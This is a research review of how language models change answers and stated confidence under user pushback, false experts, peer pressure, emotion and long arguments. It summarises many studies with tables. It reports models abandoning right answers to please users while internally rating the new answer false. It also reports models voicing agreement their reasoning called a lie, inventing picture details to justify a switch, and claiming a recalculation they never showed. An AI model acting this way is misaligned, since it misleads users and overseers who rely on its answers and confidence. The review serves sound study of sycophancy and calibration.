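The main outcomes are accuracy and stated confidence. Researchers should use them to calculate an ECE, an AUROC and a Brier score for each condition, to distinguish better judgement from a uniform drop in confidence. Coders who don't know the condition could count the considerations that go against the model's answer. Researchers should also ask the model to state its confidence once for the described reader and once, in a copy of the conversation, for a private grader, to test whether it adjusts the number to its audience.

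The experiment needs models whose reasoning the researchers can turn off, because a reasoning model may reach an answer in its hidden reasoning before it writes anything, which would make the order of the visible text meaningless. The considerations should be the same length in every condition, since extra thinking could improve accuracy on its own. An additional condition should present the early answer as another model's, to separate the effect of commitment from the effect of having an answer in the text.

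The experiment would also need far more than 24 runs per condition. It would estimate the reader's effect on overconfidence when the model answers first, minus the same effect when it reasons first. If this difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 50 points, about 800 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points. With 24 questions, the average difference would have to be about 29 points for the same chance of detection.

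A final condition could leave out the reader and tell the model to list objections before it answers. If that improved the Brier score as much as an unknown reader did, developers could ask for objections directly and wouldn't need to invent an audience.

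## What happens when a user disagrees

In 2023, Laban and colleagues showed in the FlipFlop experiment that asking "Are you sure?" makes language models change their answers. The models' accuracy fell, so they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, although the question contained no information about which answers were wrong. Newer experiments test the effect of the objection separately from that of any alternative answer the user offers, and some also track the model's confidence.

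### Objecting and supplying an answer

A user who replies "No, it's Sydney" both rejects the model's answer and supplies another. In *Not One Belief*, Duc-Vinh Tran tests the objection and the alternative answer separately. The model answers a short factual question, then the user sends one of several fixed messages. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. The table shows what happened to those answers and to the 81 wrong ones.

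| User's message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Change in stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 | −10 points |
| Says the answer is correct | 8 | 2 | −10 points |
| Objects, names no answer | 71 | 12 | −16 points |
| Names a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | −14 points |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 30 | 0 | −17 points |
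| Names the right answer | 10 | 57 | −8 points |
| Objects and names the right answer | 15 | 65 | −15 points |

The model corrected many errors only when the user supplied the right answer. When the user objected without naming an answer, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, because the model gave up 60% of its right answers and fixed 15% of its wrong ones. A wrong answer from the user was less persuasive when it came with an objection, and the reason is unclear. Most of the 15 losses in the last row are scoring artefacts, in which the first answer was also acceptable.

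Stated confidence fell after every message, whatever happened to accuracy. It fell by 10 points when the user said the answer was correct, though by the Bayesian standard it should have risen, and by 15 points when the user's corrections raised accuracy to 85%. In this model, stated confidence seems to drop because the conversation continues, and what the user says seems to have little effect.

The effect of naming an answer doesn't depend on the exact wording. Across 27 everyday paraphrases, Qwen2.5-7B corrected itself on 27.5% of all questions when the user named the right answer and on 2.6% when the user named none. The pattern held in other open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, where naming the right answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. The models differed more in how easily a wrong answer swayed them. When a user objected and named a wrong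 answer on the same 200 questions, Phi-4 lost 8 right answers and Llama 3 8B lost 56.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Under pushback, a Qwen and a Llama model gave up 42% and 43% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. *SycEval*, which tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions, found the opposite imbalance, with changes leading to a right answer in 43.5% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.7%. Such figures depend on how often the first answer was wrong and whether the objection contained the right answer, as well as on the model.

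Errors that survive one request to answer again are hard to fix without new information. Tran kept asking Qwen2.5-7B about its 81 errors until the tenth turn, and it fixed three. Starting a fresh chat fixed none. When the user offered the option to abstain, the model abstained on 94% of its errors but also on 62% of its right answers. Naming the right answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing. In two replications on four models, no message without an answer reached the preset threshold of fixing 15% of the errors under the planned scoring.

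Documents affect models' answers in the same way as users do. When Tran inserted a retrieved sentence that contained the answer, four models fixed 67% to 76% of their stubborn errors. When the inserted sentence looked relevant but lacked the answer, they fixed 2% to 12%, and their accuracy on questions they had already answered correctly fell from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

### Four confidence signals on the same transcripts

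Tran recorded the model's stated confidence, the likelihood of the answer's tokens, P(True), and the output of a probe trained on the first answers and then left unchanged. The table compares these four signals before and after the user objected and named a wrong answer. The objections lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 59% to 44% on the 195 questions with usable ratings.

| Signal | Average change | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
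| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token likelihood | +0.02 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | −0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

After the user objected, the ECE of stated confidence fell, while that of token likelihood nearly doubled. The fall is misleading as a sign of better calibration, because average stated confidence dropped from 28% to 10% and was more than 30 points below accuracy both before and after the objection. The figures imply that the model was at first overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others, then underconfident in almost all of them. Stated confidence did become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

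P(True) shows most clearly what happened when the model gave in. It fell by 0.85 on average when an answer changed from right to wrong, so the model rated its new answer as very probably false. By this measure, the model had adopted the user's answer without accepting it as true. The probe's score, by contrast, rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong when the user merely asked again, so it followed the answer the model kept, whether or not that answer was true.

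Several of these results hold only for Qwen2.5-7B, though the signals also disagree in other models. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after all four main kinds of message (asking again, agreeing, and objecting with a wrong or a right answer) on all six question sets, which happened in no other model family. Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four. The probe's rise on persistent errors held up on new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, and to a lesser degree in Llama 3 8B, but not in four other models. The ECE and AUROC figures come from one model, one question set and one kind of message. Tran predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell, so most of the later analysis is exploratory.

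### Changed answers with unchanged confidence

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current hosted models, whereas Tran tested no commercial ones. The models answered questions about computer-generated pictures of things like block towers and gear trains, and the program that drew each picture also computed the correct answer. After the model answered, the user asserted a different answer, with or without a reason, or said only that the answer might be different. Under this pushback, Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned 6% more of its right answers than when the user simply asked for a final answer. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5, 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66% for Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the least likely to accept corrections.

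That experiment did not record the models' confidence before the challenge, so the evidence on stated confidence comes from a separate experiment that used peers instead of a user. The models answered open-ended questions about 2,000 pictures and stated their confidence from 0 to 1. They then saw three anonymous replies and answered again. In one condition, the replies came from other models. In another, the researchers invented three peers who all gave the same answer, which always contradicted the model's. The table shows the results of the second condition for the eight models with nearly complete confidence ratings.

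| Model | Extra right answers abandoned | Mean stated confidence before | Mean stated confidence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 52% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Inkling | 40% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% | 92.6% | 88.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 16% | 82.3% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 75.1% | 73.7% |
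| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 95.0% | 95.7% |

Mean stated confidence changed by at most 7.9 points across all ten models and all conditions. The largest change was an increase for Claude Sonnet 5 after receiving other models' replies. Two models are missing many usable ratings because their replies hit a length limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave usable ratings both times for only 51% to 56% of questions, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so for 69% to 82%.

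These averages also mix good changes with bad ones, because the invented peers gave the right answer whenever the model had been wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna's published rates imply that about a quarter of its first answers were right, and about three quarters were right after it saw the peers' answers. A stable average could hide a small fall in confidence on questions where the model should have kept its answer, but not a large one. About one answer in six went from right to wrong. Even if the model had stated 100% confidence in every other answer, its confidence in these wrong answers would have to average about 70% to produce the overall mean of 95.1%.

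In one example from the study, two models stated 0.99 confidence both before and after the user disagreed, although one abandoned the right answer and the other kept it. The model that changed its answer justified the new one by describing three holes that were not in the picture.

When a model gives in to a user's objection, high stated confidence in the new answer is worse for the user than a visible drop. Suppose a model correctly gives diagnosis A at 92% confidence, a doctor objects, and the model switches to B at 95%. If it had given B at 50%, the doctor would know that the question was open and might order another test. At 95%, the doctor's own mistake appears to have independent support. Software that sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would also let B through.

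By Bayes' rule, such a switch would be justified only if the objection were more than 200 times as likely if B were right as if A were. Three independent advisers who all chose B would provide about that much evidence if each was right 86% of the time on a two-option question. One doctor's doubt is weaker evidence than that, and so are three identical replies from strangers.

### Peer pressure without peers

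Attributing the answers to anonymous peers may not have mattered much. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. They inserted six lines of text between a model's first and second answers. In the main condition, every line read "The answer is B", where B stands for the model's most probable wrong option, and nothing indicated who had written it.

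| Text between the two answers | Right answers abandoned |
| --- | --- |
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six statements of an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six statements of the right answer | 25.7% |
| Six statements of a wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six statements of a wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity remained when the lines were not attributed to anyone. Attributing them to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on reduced it, while attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79%. Some of the 66.5% is probably general disturbance from the inserted text, since the models gave up a quarter of their right answers even when all six lines agreed with them. Compared with the other rows with six inserted lines, asserting the wrong answer accounts for roughly 40 to 50 percentage points.

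Together with Tran's results, this suggests that models give too much weight to any answer that appears in the text. It also fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that models don't adopt false claims mainly to please the user. A user who keeps repeating a wrong answer may persuade a model simply because the answer is in the text, although in a follow-up with two of the models, one unattributed line had more effect than six.

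After switching, the models gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06 at the start. Their original right answers had averaged 0.90. These figures are token probabilities, which Hu and Qu computed from the scores for the option letters, not stated confidence. The prompts did ask for a confidence rating from 1 to 10, but Hu and Qu left it out of their analysis. A high token probability also doesn't establish that a model accepts its new answer, since Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) collapsed in this situation in Tran's experiment.

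The models' explanations were no more helpful than their probabilities. When Hu and Qu asked them to justify switching answers without any speaker, 95% of the replies gave arguments about the subject matter, and only 1.4% acknowledged that the model had reconsidered.

### Disagreement over many turns

Most of these tests contain a single objection, while real users may argue for much longer. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which records how soon a model gives in over several turns and how often it changes its stance. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended two of its scenarios to as many as 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a confidently mistaken user and answers each reply with a new one-sentence argument. In one scenario the user holds a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and in the other a stereotype. The tested model "collapses"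 when it asserts the user's claim in its own voice as generally true. Each figure in the table is the share of 100 conversations in which the model had collapsed by that point.

| Model | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 10 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
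| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-belief figures include two to eight conversations per model in which the first reply already lacked the correct position. Because a conversation ends at the first collapse, the rates can't fall over time, and the test doesn't measure whether a model would have recovered. The collapse rate among conversations still going is more informative. Of the 75 GPT-5.6 Terra conversations that survived the fifth turn, 20 collapsed in the next five turns. Of the 42 that survived the twentieth, 7 collapsed in the last five, so the pressure still worked late in the conversation, but more slowly.

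DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 50% of conversations when the simulated user could adapt, compared with 20% when the user followed SYCON Bench's fixed scripts. A benchmark with scripted objections may therefore make a model look steadier than it would be against a determined person. The 25-turn figures measure resistance to a stream of new, mostly fallacious arguments, which is harder than resisting repetition.

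Tang and colleagues didn't ask models to state their confidence, but they could read the reasoning that four models produced before a collapse. That reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and scenario. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out. These findings support the idea that models often concede without changing their assessment. The evidence is limited because another model classified the reasoning, and a correct fact can appear there after the model has stopped relying on it. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged its own collapses, although a human who checked 100 verdicts across the models agreed with 88% of them.

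Stated confidence sometimes falls over a long argument. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracked confidence ratings from 0 to 5 over several rounds of persuasion. Ratings declined progressively when a model eventually changed its answer, but stayed high when the answer survived every round. A user who saw those ratings would have had some warning. The difference from the flat averages in *Geometric Parrots* may come from the models, the number of rounds, or plotting changed and unchanged answers separately.

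### What a flip rate conceals

A flip rate mixes corrections with capitulations, and it also depends heavily on how the user words the disagreement. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations with and without one line of pushback and counted only the difference. They tested eleven commercial models, mainly on 240 short moral stories that the models had to judge wrong or acceptable.

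Some lines stated the opposite verdict, such as that the user was fairly confident the action was wrong. Others only objected, as in "I don't think your answer is right." In free-form replies, the model rankings under the two kinds of line were almost unrelated (average rank correlation −0.01), even though rejecting one of two possible verdicts implies the other. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often after the opposing opinion but only 5 points more often after the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 3 points more often after the opinion and 15 points more often after the objection, so which of the two looks more sycophantic depends on the sentence the researcher chose. The rankings were more similar when the models had to answer yes or no.

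Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models a long calculation with a known result, which had to be placed above or below a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed fresh working in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Of those replies to challenges, 85% to 94% ended on the correct side of the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating, and after an opposing opinion it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one replay, where the true value was 87 and the threshold was 93.5, it had first computed 93. When the user disagreed, it announced a careful recalculation but showed no working and reported 94, which moved its answer to the wrong side of the threshold.

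Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the user's disagreement. A model's answers vary between attempts, and if the recorded answer is one it rarely gives, it will often return to its usual answer on the next turn. In *Geometric Parrots*, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 12.8% of its right answers when it was simply asked for a final answer. Without this kind of control, researchers would attribute all of these changes to pressure.

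Models now vary widely in how readily they change their answers. GPT-6 Astra changed its first recorded verdict twice in 24,000 replays of the moral stories, and Claude Opus 5 barely changed its verdicts. The stories have no answer key, so there is no way to tell this steadiness from rigidity. It also doesn't carry over to every task, since Claude Opus 5 gave up more than a third of its correct answers to questions about pictures.

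### Does initial confidence predict resistance?

If confidence protects an answer, a model that states 95% confidence in it should keep it when a user mistakenly objects. Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest some protection, since models switched less often on questions they had always answered the same way.

Huang and Zhang also found a large effect of this kind. Before showing each model an opposing opinion, they asked for its verdict on every story 21 times. The opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on stories where those 21 verdicts were clearly divided than on stories where they all agreed. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, measured confidence as the gap in token probability between the right answer and the wrong answer that the user or group then pushed. When that gap exceeded 0.6, InternLM3-8B almost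 never gave in. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models that hedged more in their first answer were also more likely to abandon it later.

High initial confidence does not reliably protect an answer, however. In Zhang and Chen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B still complied with a single user around 20% of the time at a gap of 0.8. Qwen2.5-7B complied with an aggressive group more than 60% of the time even when its initial confidence was near 100%. Hu and Qu found that initial token probability predicted flips with a median AUROC of only 0.62. Even when that probability exceeded 0.99, the unattributed lines changed 52% to 70% of right answers. This may be partly because the pressure in their tests was strong enough to overwhelm differences in confidence.

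Even when a model's confident answers are much less likely to change under pressure, they can account for most of the changes because there are so many of them. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 92 percentage points more often on the ten stories where its earlier attempts were most divided, and 17.5 points more often where all 21 attempts had agreed. Yet the stories with unanimous verdicts accounted for about 60% of the total effect, so a user who distrusted only the hesitant answers would miss most of the ones that pressure could change.

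Nearly all of this evidence concerns token probabilities or repeated answers. For stated confidence, *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* reports that models changed their answers sooner when their initial confidence ratings were lower. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks how ready a model is to stand by its answer. But in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, models resisted persuasion less when they had to state their confidence with each answer. A model may therefore be easier to sway when a researcher asks it to rate its confidence than in an ordinary chat.

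## Authority, flattery, threats and high stakes

Users often support a wrong claim by citing a qualification, praising the model, getting angry or stressing how much depends on the reply, rather than by giving an argument. To measure the effect of such an addition, researchers have to compare the same wrong claim with and without it. Many studies don't test the claim on its own, so they measure only the combined effect of the claim and the addition.

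### A confident false expert

Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni's *PARROT* asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, each in two versions. One version contained only the question, and the other added a message from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, who was confident that a particular wrong option was correct. The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer to the second version matched the expert's.

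The researchers measured confidence with token probabilities. They read the log-probability m of each option's label at the point where the model gives its final answer, then converted these into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(m_y / τ) / Σ exp(m_k / τ)

The sum runs over all options k. The constant τ controls how extreme the probabilities are, and the researchers chose it so that average confidence matched accuracy on a held-out set of neutral questions.

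| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, false expert | Follow rate | Change in probability of right option | Change in probability of expert's option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 4% | 94% | −33 points | +65 points |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 80% | −51 points | +69 points |
| DeepSeek Chat | 81% | 50% | 44% | −17 points | +31 points |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 71% | 16% | −5 points | +6 points |
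| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 11% | no data | no data |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 76% | 10% | −1 point | +2 points |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 4% | unclear | unclear |

The follow rate overstates the expert's influence on accurate models, because it includes questions on which the model had already chosen the expert's option. GPT-5 agreed with the expert on 47 questions, but it had given the same answer to 35 of them in the neutral version. Those 35 are about a third of its 101 errors in that version, as chance would predict with three wrong options. GPT-5 switched from a right answer to the expert's wrong one on only 7 of 1,201 questions, while GPT-4 did so on 698 of 939, or 74%.

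A model can be right to follow an expert. Suppose a model is 87% sure of A, with the rest of its probability spread evenly over three other options, and an expert who is right 90% of the time says B. If the expert's errors are also spread evenly, the model should switch to B, but with only 55% confidence. GPT-4 gave an average probability of 87% to its right answers and 95% to the wrong answers it took from the expert. Even if some of these switches were reasonable, 95% confidence in them was too high. PARROT can't show which switches were reasonable, because its experts are always wrong and a model does best by ignoring them.

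The expert also made GPT-4 less confident in correct answers that it kept. Çelebi and colleagues report that its ECE on these questions rose by 0.076, which means its confidence fell by about 8 percentage points, since all the answers were right.

Models followed the expert more often in subjects where they were weaker. GPT-4's follow rate was 43% on elementary mathematics and 98% on obscure facts about the world. On 100 harder, open-ended science questions, GPT-5's follow rate was 14%, although its accuracy was slightly higher with the false expert (61%) than without (58%).

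### What the title adds

PARROT has no condition in which someone makes the same wrong claim without a title. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the speaker's title. It tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families on about 42,000 factual questions. In most versions, the user wrote "I think the answer is X" and added a detail, such as being an expert in the area, an expert in something else or not an expert.

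The user's opinion changed the models' answers, but claimed expertise made almost no difference, with accuracy varying by at most 2 points across the three versions. An expert's opinion usually deserves more weight than a layperson's, so by the Bayesian standard the models gave either the expert too little weight or the layperson too much.

Other changes had larger effects. Accuracy fell by 16 points when the user attributed a wrong answer to an unnamed expert. It fell the most, from 57% to 28%, when the user wrote, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may work because it prompts the model to continue a shared view instead of judging the claim.

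Experiments with pictures also suggest that some forms of pressure are stronger than a title. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested Grok 4.2 Reasoning, Mistral Small 4, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini on questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs of people. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, then pushed a wrong answer in five ways, either with the question or after the model had answered. The table gives the share of correct answers that models abandoned for the user's wrong one, averaged over the five models.

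| Form of pressure | Together with the question | After the model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare statement of the wrong answer | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claimed authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Social consensus | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| User's belief | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| User's strong conviction | 24.0% | 23.8% |

A bare statement may sway models most because it reads like information supplied with the question, whereas "I believe" marks a claim as someone's opinion. This explanation fits Hu and Qu's finding that wrong answers without a speaker swayed small models more than the same answers attributed to numbered people. When Islam and colleagues tested three other wordings of each kind of pressure, the bare statement and claimed authority remained the two strongest, but the order of the other three was less certain.

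Some models resisted pressure better when it came after they had answered, but others did not. Grok 4.2 adopted the wrong answer in 39% of cases when a claimed authority's message came with the question, but in only 1% when it came after Grok's own answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average compliance across all five kinds of pressure rose from 40% to 51% when the pressure came after its answer.

### Authority against written evidence

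A user may also cite experts to dispute a document that the model can read. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) asked 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to choose the right confidence label for each of 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment. The assessment's authors had labelled their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. In the authority condition, the user reported that several researchers favoured a different label, always one at the far end of the scale.

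The researchers varied how much of the assessment the models could read. The table shows accuracy when the user cited the researchers.

| Text supplied | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 4.3% | 7.4% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| Claim and evidence | 38.1% | 26.6% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| Also the gaps in research | 35.8% | 29.2% | 11.7% | 19.4% |
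| Also the authors' account of their confidence | 58.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 49.6% |

Evidence helped Mistral and Qwen resist the user but made Gemma and Llama more compliant, especially when the prompt also described gaps in the research. A passage on what scientists don't know may make the user's doubts seem more plausible. The recovery in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the authors' stated confidence largely reveals the answer.

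The user's message ended with a request to "rate it accordingly", so a model that complied might have been following an instruction without changing its assessment. Also, 54% of the claims are labelled "high", so a model could score 54% by always giving that answer. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% both with and without the appeal to authority, which may reflect a fixed answer more than resistance to pressure.

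Koneru and colleagues also used token probabilities for the four labels. These labels describe the strength of a scientific finding, not the model's confidence in its own answer. A reader could still be misled in much the same way, since a finding rated high confidence in the assessment would appear weak because a user said it was.

### Flattery, politeness and self-doubt

General praise should change neither a model's answer nor its confidence, but few experiments test compliments directly. In one of the claim-framing conditions, the user gave a wrong answer and added "I always trust AI expertise." In another, the user warned that they would be evaluating the model's response. Accuracy differed by at most 2 points between these two conditions.

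*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* tested a wider range of social strategies, based on a theory of communication that distinguishes a message's source, wording and receiver. Fan Huang, Haewoon Kwak and Jisun An had a simulated persuader argue for a wrong answer to yes-or-no questions for up to four turns. The persuader used repetition, logical arguments, appeals to credibility and emotional appeals, with or without one of six additions. After each turn, the researchers checked the model's answer with a separate prompt.

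The table averages the results over six models and three question sets. Resistance is the share of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one within four turns.

| Addition to the persuader's argument | Average resistance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 33.1% |
| Source is "one of us" | 34.6% |
| Source has a supervisory role | 33.0% |
| Polite wording | 40.6% |
| Statistics | 38.3% |
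| Model takes on low self-esteem | 30.0% |
| Model takes on a confirmation bias | 34.1% |

Authority made no difference on average, but it had opposite effects on some models. On general-knowledge questions, a supervisor's message lowered Llama 3.3 70B's resistance to persuasion from 45% to 32% and raised Mistral 7B's from 9% to 27%. Polite wording, which is not the same as flattery, mostly made models harder to persuade. However, GPT-4o wrote the polite versions and may have weakened the claims while softening their tone.

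The appeals to the receiver were in the system prompt, where developers normally tell a model how to behave, so they are not really user pressure. A model that gives way after being told to doubt itself may simply be following instructions. The low self-esteem prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's resistance by 19 points on average but had little effect on most of the other models.

### Anger, threats and high stakes

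Anger and high stakes, like threats, may be a reason to check an answer but are seldom evidence that it is wrong.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on factual questions with added expressions of anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement. The questions came from a sycophancy test in which users suggest answers, often wrong ones. Accuracy changed most with encouragement written by people, rising from 91% to 93%, and fell by about 0.1 percentage points with anger. Accuracy without any emotional text varied from 89% to 93% between comparisons, so all these differences could be chance.

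Emotion had a clearer effect on the tone of feedback. GPT-4o mini commented on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions with and without the emotional text, then judged which of its two comments was more positive. For mathematical solutions, using emotional text that GPT-4o mini had generated, it chose the comment written with that text 73% of the time when the text was encouraging and 27% of the time when it expressed insecurity. But warmer feedback is not necessarily less accurate, and Patel and colleagues did not ask the model how confident it was.

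The claim-framing study tested stakes by having the user say either that the response was for a very important project or that they were just curious. It also compared users who had already submitted an answer with users who were still exploring the options. Accuracy varied by at most 4 points in either comparison. But the models had to reply with only a word or phrase and no reasoning, so they had little opportunity to check their answers more carefully when the stakes were higher.

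The instruction "Do not let me down with a wrong answer" is the closest these experiments come to a threat. It changed accuracy by at most 2 points compared with telling the model that it didn't necessarily have to be accurate. The aggressive group in Zhang and Chen's experiment was more hostile, but the experiment measured token probabilities, not stated confidence. Few studies, if any, directly test how threats affect stated confidence. A weak effect from an annoyed or disappointed user is little evidence of what would happen if a user threatened to shut the model down or report it.

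### Does the wording of pressure matter?

Two studies from late 2026 seem to conflict on how much wording matters. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with reasoning switched off, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. After the model answered, the user pushed a fixed answer or opinion three times. The push was the same in every condition, but some versions opened with a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and others with an expression of emotion. By the end, models had adopted the user's position in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotion.

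In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) compared one standard contradiction with twelve alternative messages. On average, models adopted a false answer less often after the alternatives than after the standard contradiction, by 13 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model. For Qwen, the rates for individual alternatives ranged from 22 points below the standard contradiction's rate to 8 points above it.

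The results conflict less than they appear to. In both studies, the alternatives were on average weaker than the plain baseline, so neither supports the idea that more elaborate appeals are more persuasive. The size of the difference varied between the studies, but the choice of questions and models can explain much of that variation. The eight models adopted false answers to simple factual questions in only 1.3% of conversations, so wording could make almost no difference. The three small models were much easier to sway. In a separate test with four escalating messages, they gave up between 52% and 96% of the facts they had known.

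Yang and colleagues also report that the type of task explained about 54 times as much of the variation in adoption as the form of pressure did. That ratio depends on what they varied. Their tasks ranged from simple facts to personal choices, where models endorsed the user's position 77% of the time, while the pressure differed only in its opening words. In a study with more similar tasks and more varied messages, wording would explain a larger share of the variation.

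The samples also differ greatly in size. Yang and colleagues analysed more than 17,000 conversations for their main comparison. Dutta and colleagues had 23 to 37 eligible questions per model, so one question could change a rate by 3 to 4 points. The differences Dutta and colleagues found are too consistent to be chance, since messages by two independent writers produced differences in the same direction in all three models. The exact sizes of those differences are uncertain.

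A likely explanation is that the central claim matters more than the text around it. Yang and colleagues kept the claim fixed and changed only the opening, while Dutta and colleagues rewrote the whole message. In the claim-framing study, too, extra sentences about expertise or stakes had little effect, but changing "I think" to "we think" had a large one. In the picture experiments, which rewrote the whole message, the average rate ranged from 24% to 58%. Hu and Qu's results are an exception, because identical lines were much more persuasive when they came from experts rather than numbered people.

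The placement of persuasive cues can also matter. When Dutta and colleagues spread the same cues over several turns instead of putting them all in the last one, adoption rose by 27 points for Qwen 3.5 4B. It rose by about 10 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which could be chance, and hardly changed for the DeepSeek model.

A user's emotion can also be relevant to the question they ask. When users asked Claude Sonnet 5 to endorse a personal choice and their mood turned from joy to despair, its endorsement rate fell from 85% to 30% in one turn. When users were in despair throughout, the rate at the same turn was 72%. A sudden change of mood is a sensible reason to hesitate over someone's personal decision, but not to change an answer about chemistry.

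For questions with a right answer, whether a model adopted the user's answer depended far more on its ability to check that answer than on the user's tone. On hard logic puzzles, the eight models adopted the user's answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and in 35.5% when they could not. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never adopted a wrong answer to these puzzles at maximum reasoning effort.

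### Effects on stated confidence

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) is the most direct test of how praise and criticism affect stated confidence. It gave models approving, critical or irrelevant cues and compared their stated confidence with confidence computed from their output scores. All three kinds of cue raised stated confidence, and approval raised it the most. Stated confidence also became less closely related to the output scores, and telling models to make the two match had no significant effect.

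Because irrelevant cues also raised confidence, only the additional rise after approval can be attributed to approval. In Tran's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence instead fell, whether the user agreed or disagreed. Both the rise and the fall occurred partly because the prompt contained more text. Researchers studying flattery could easily mistake this effect for a response to praise if they don't include an irrelevant control message.

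Authorship labels have much weaker effects. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logic of online comments and their confidence in each rating, both from 1 to 5. The comments were either unlabelled or labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. The models' confidence was almost the same under every label, apart from two small differences for Gemini.

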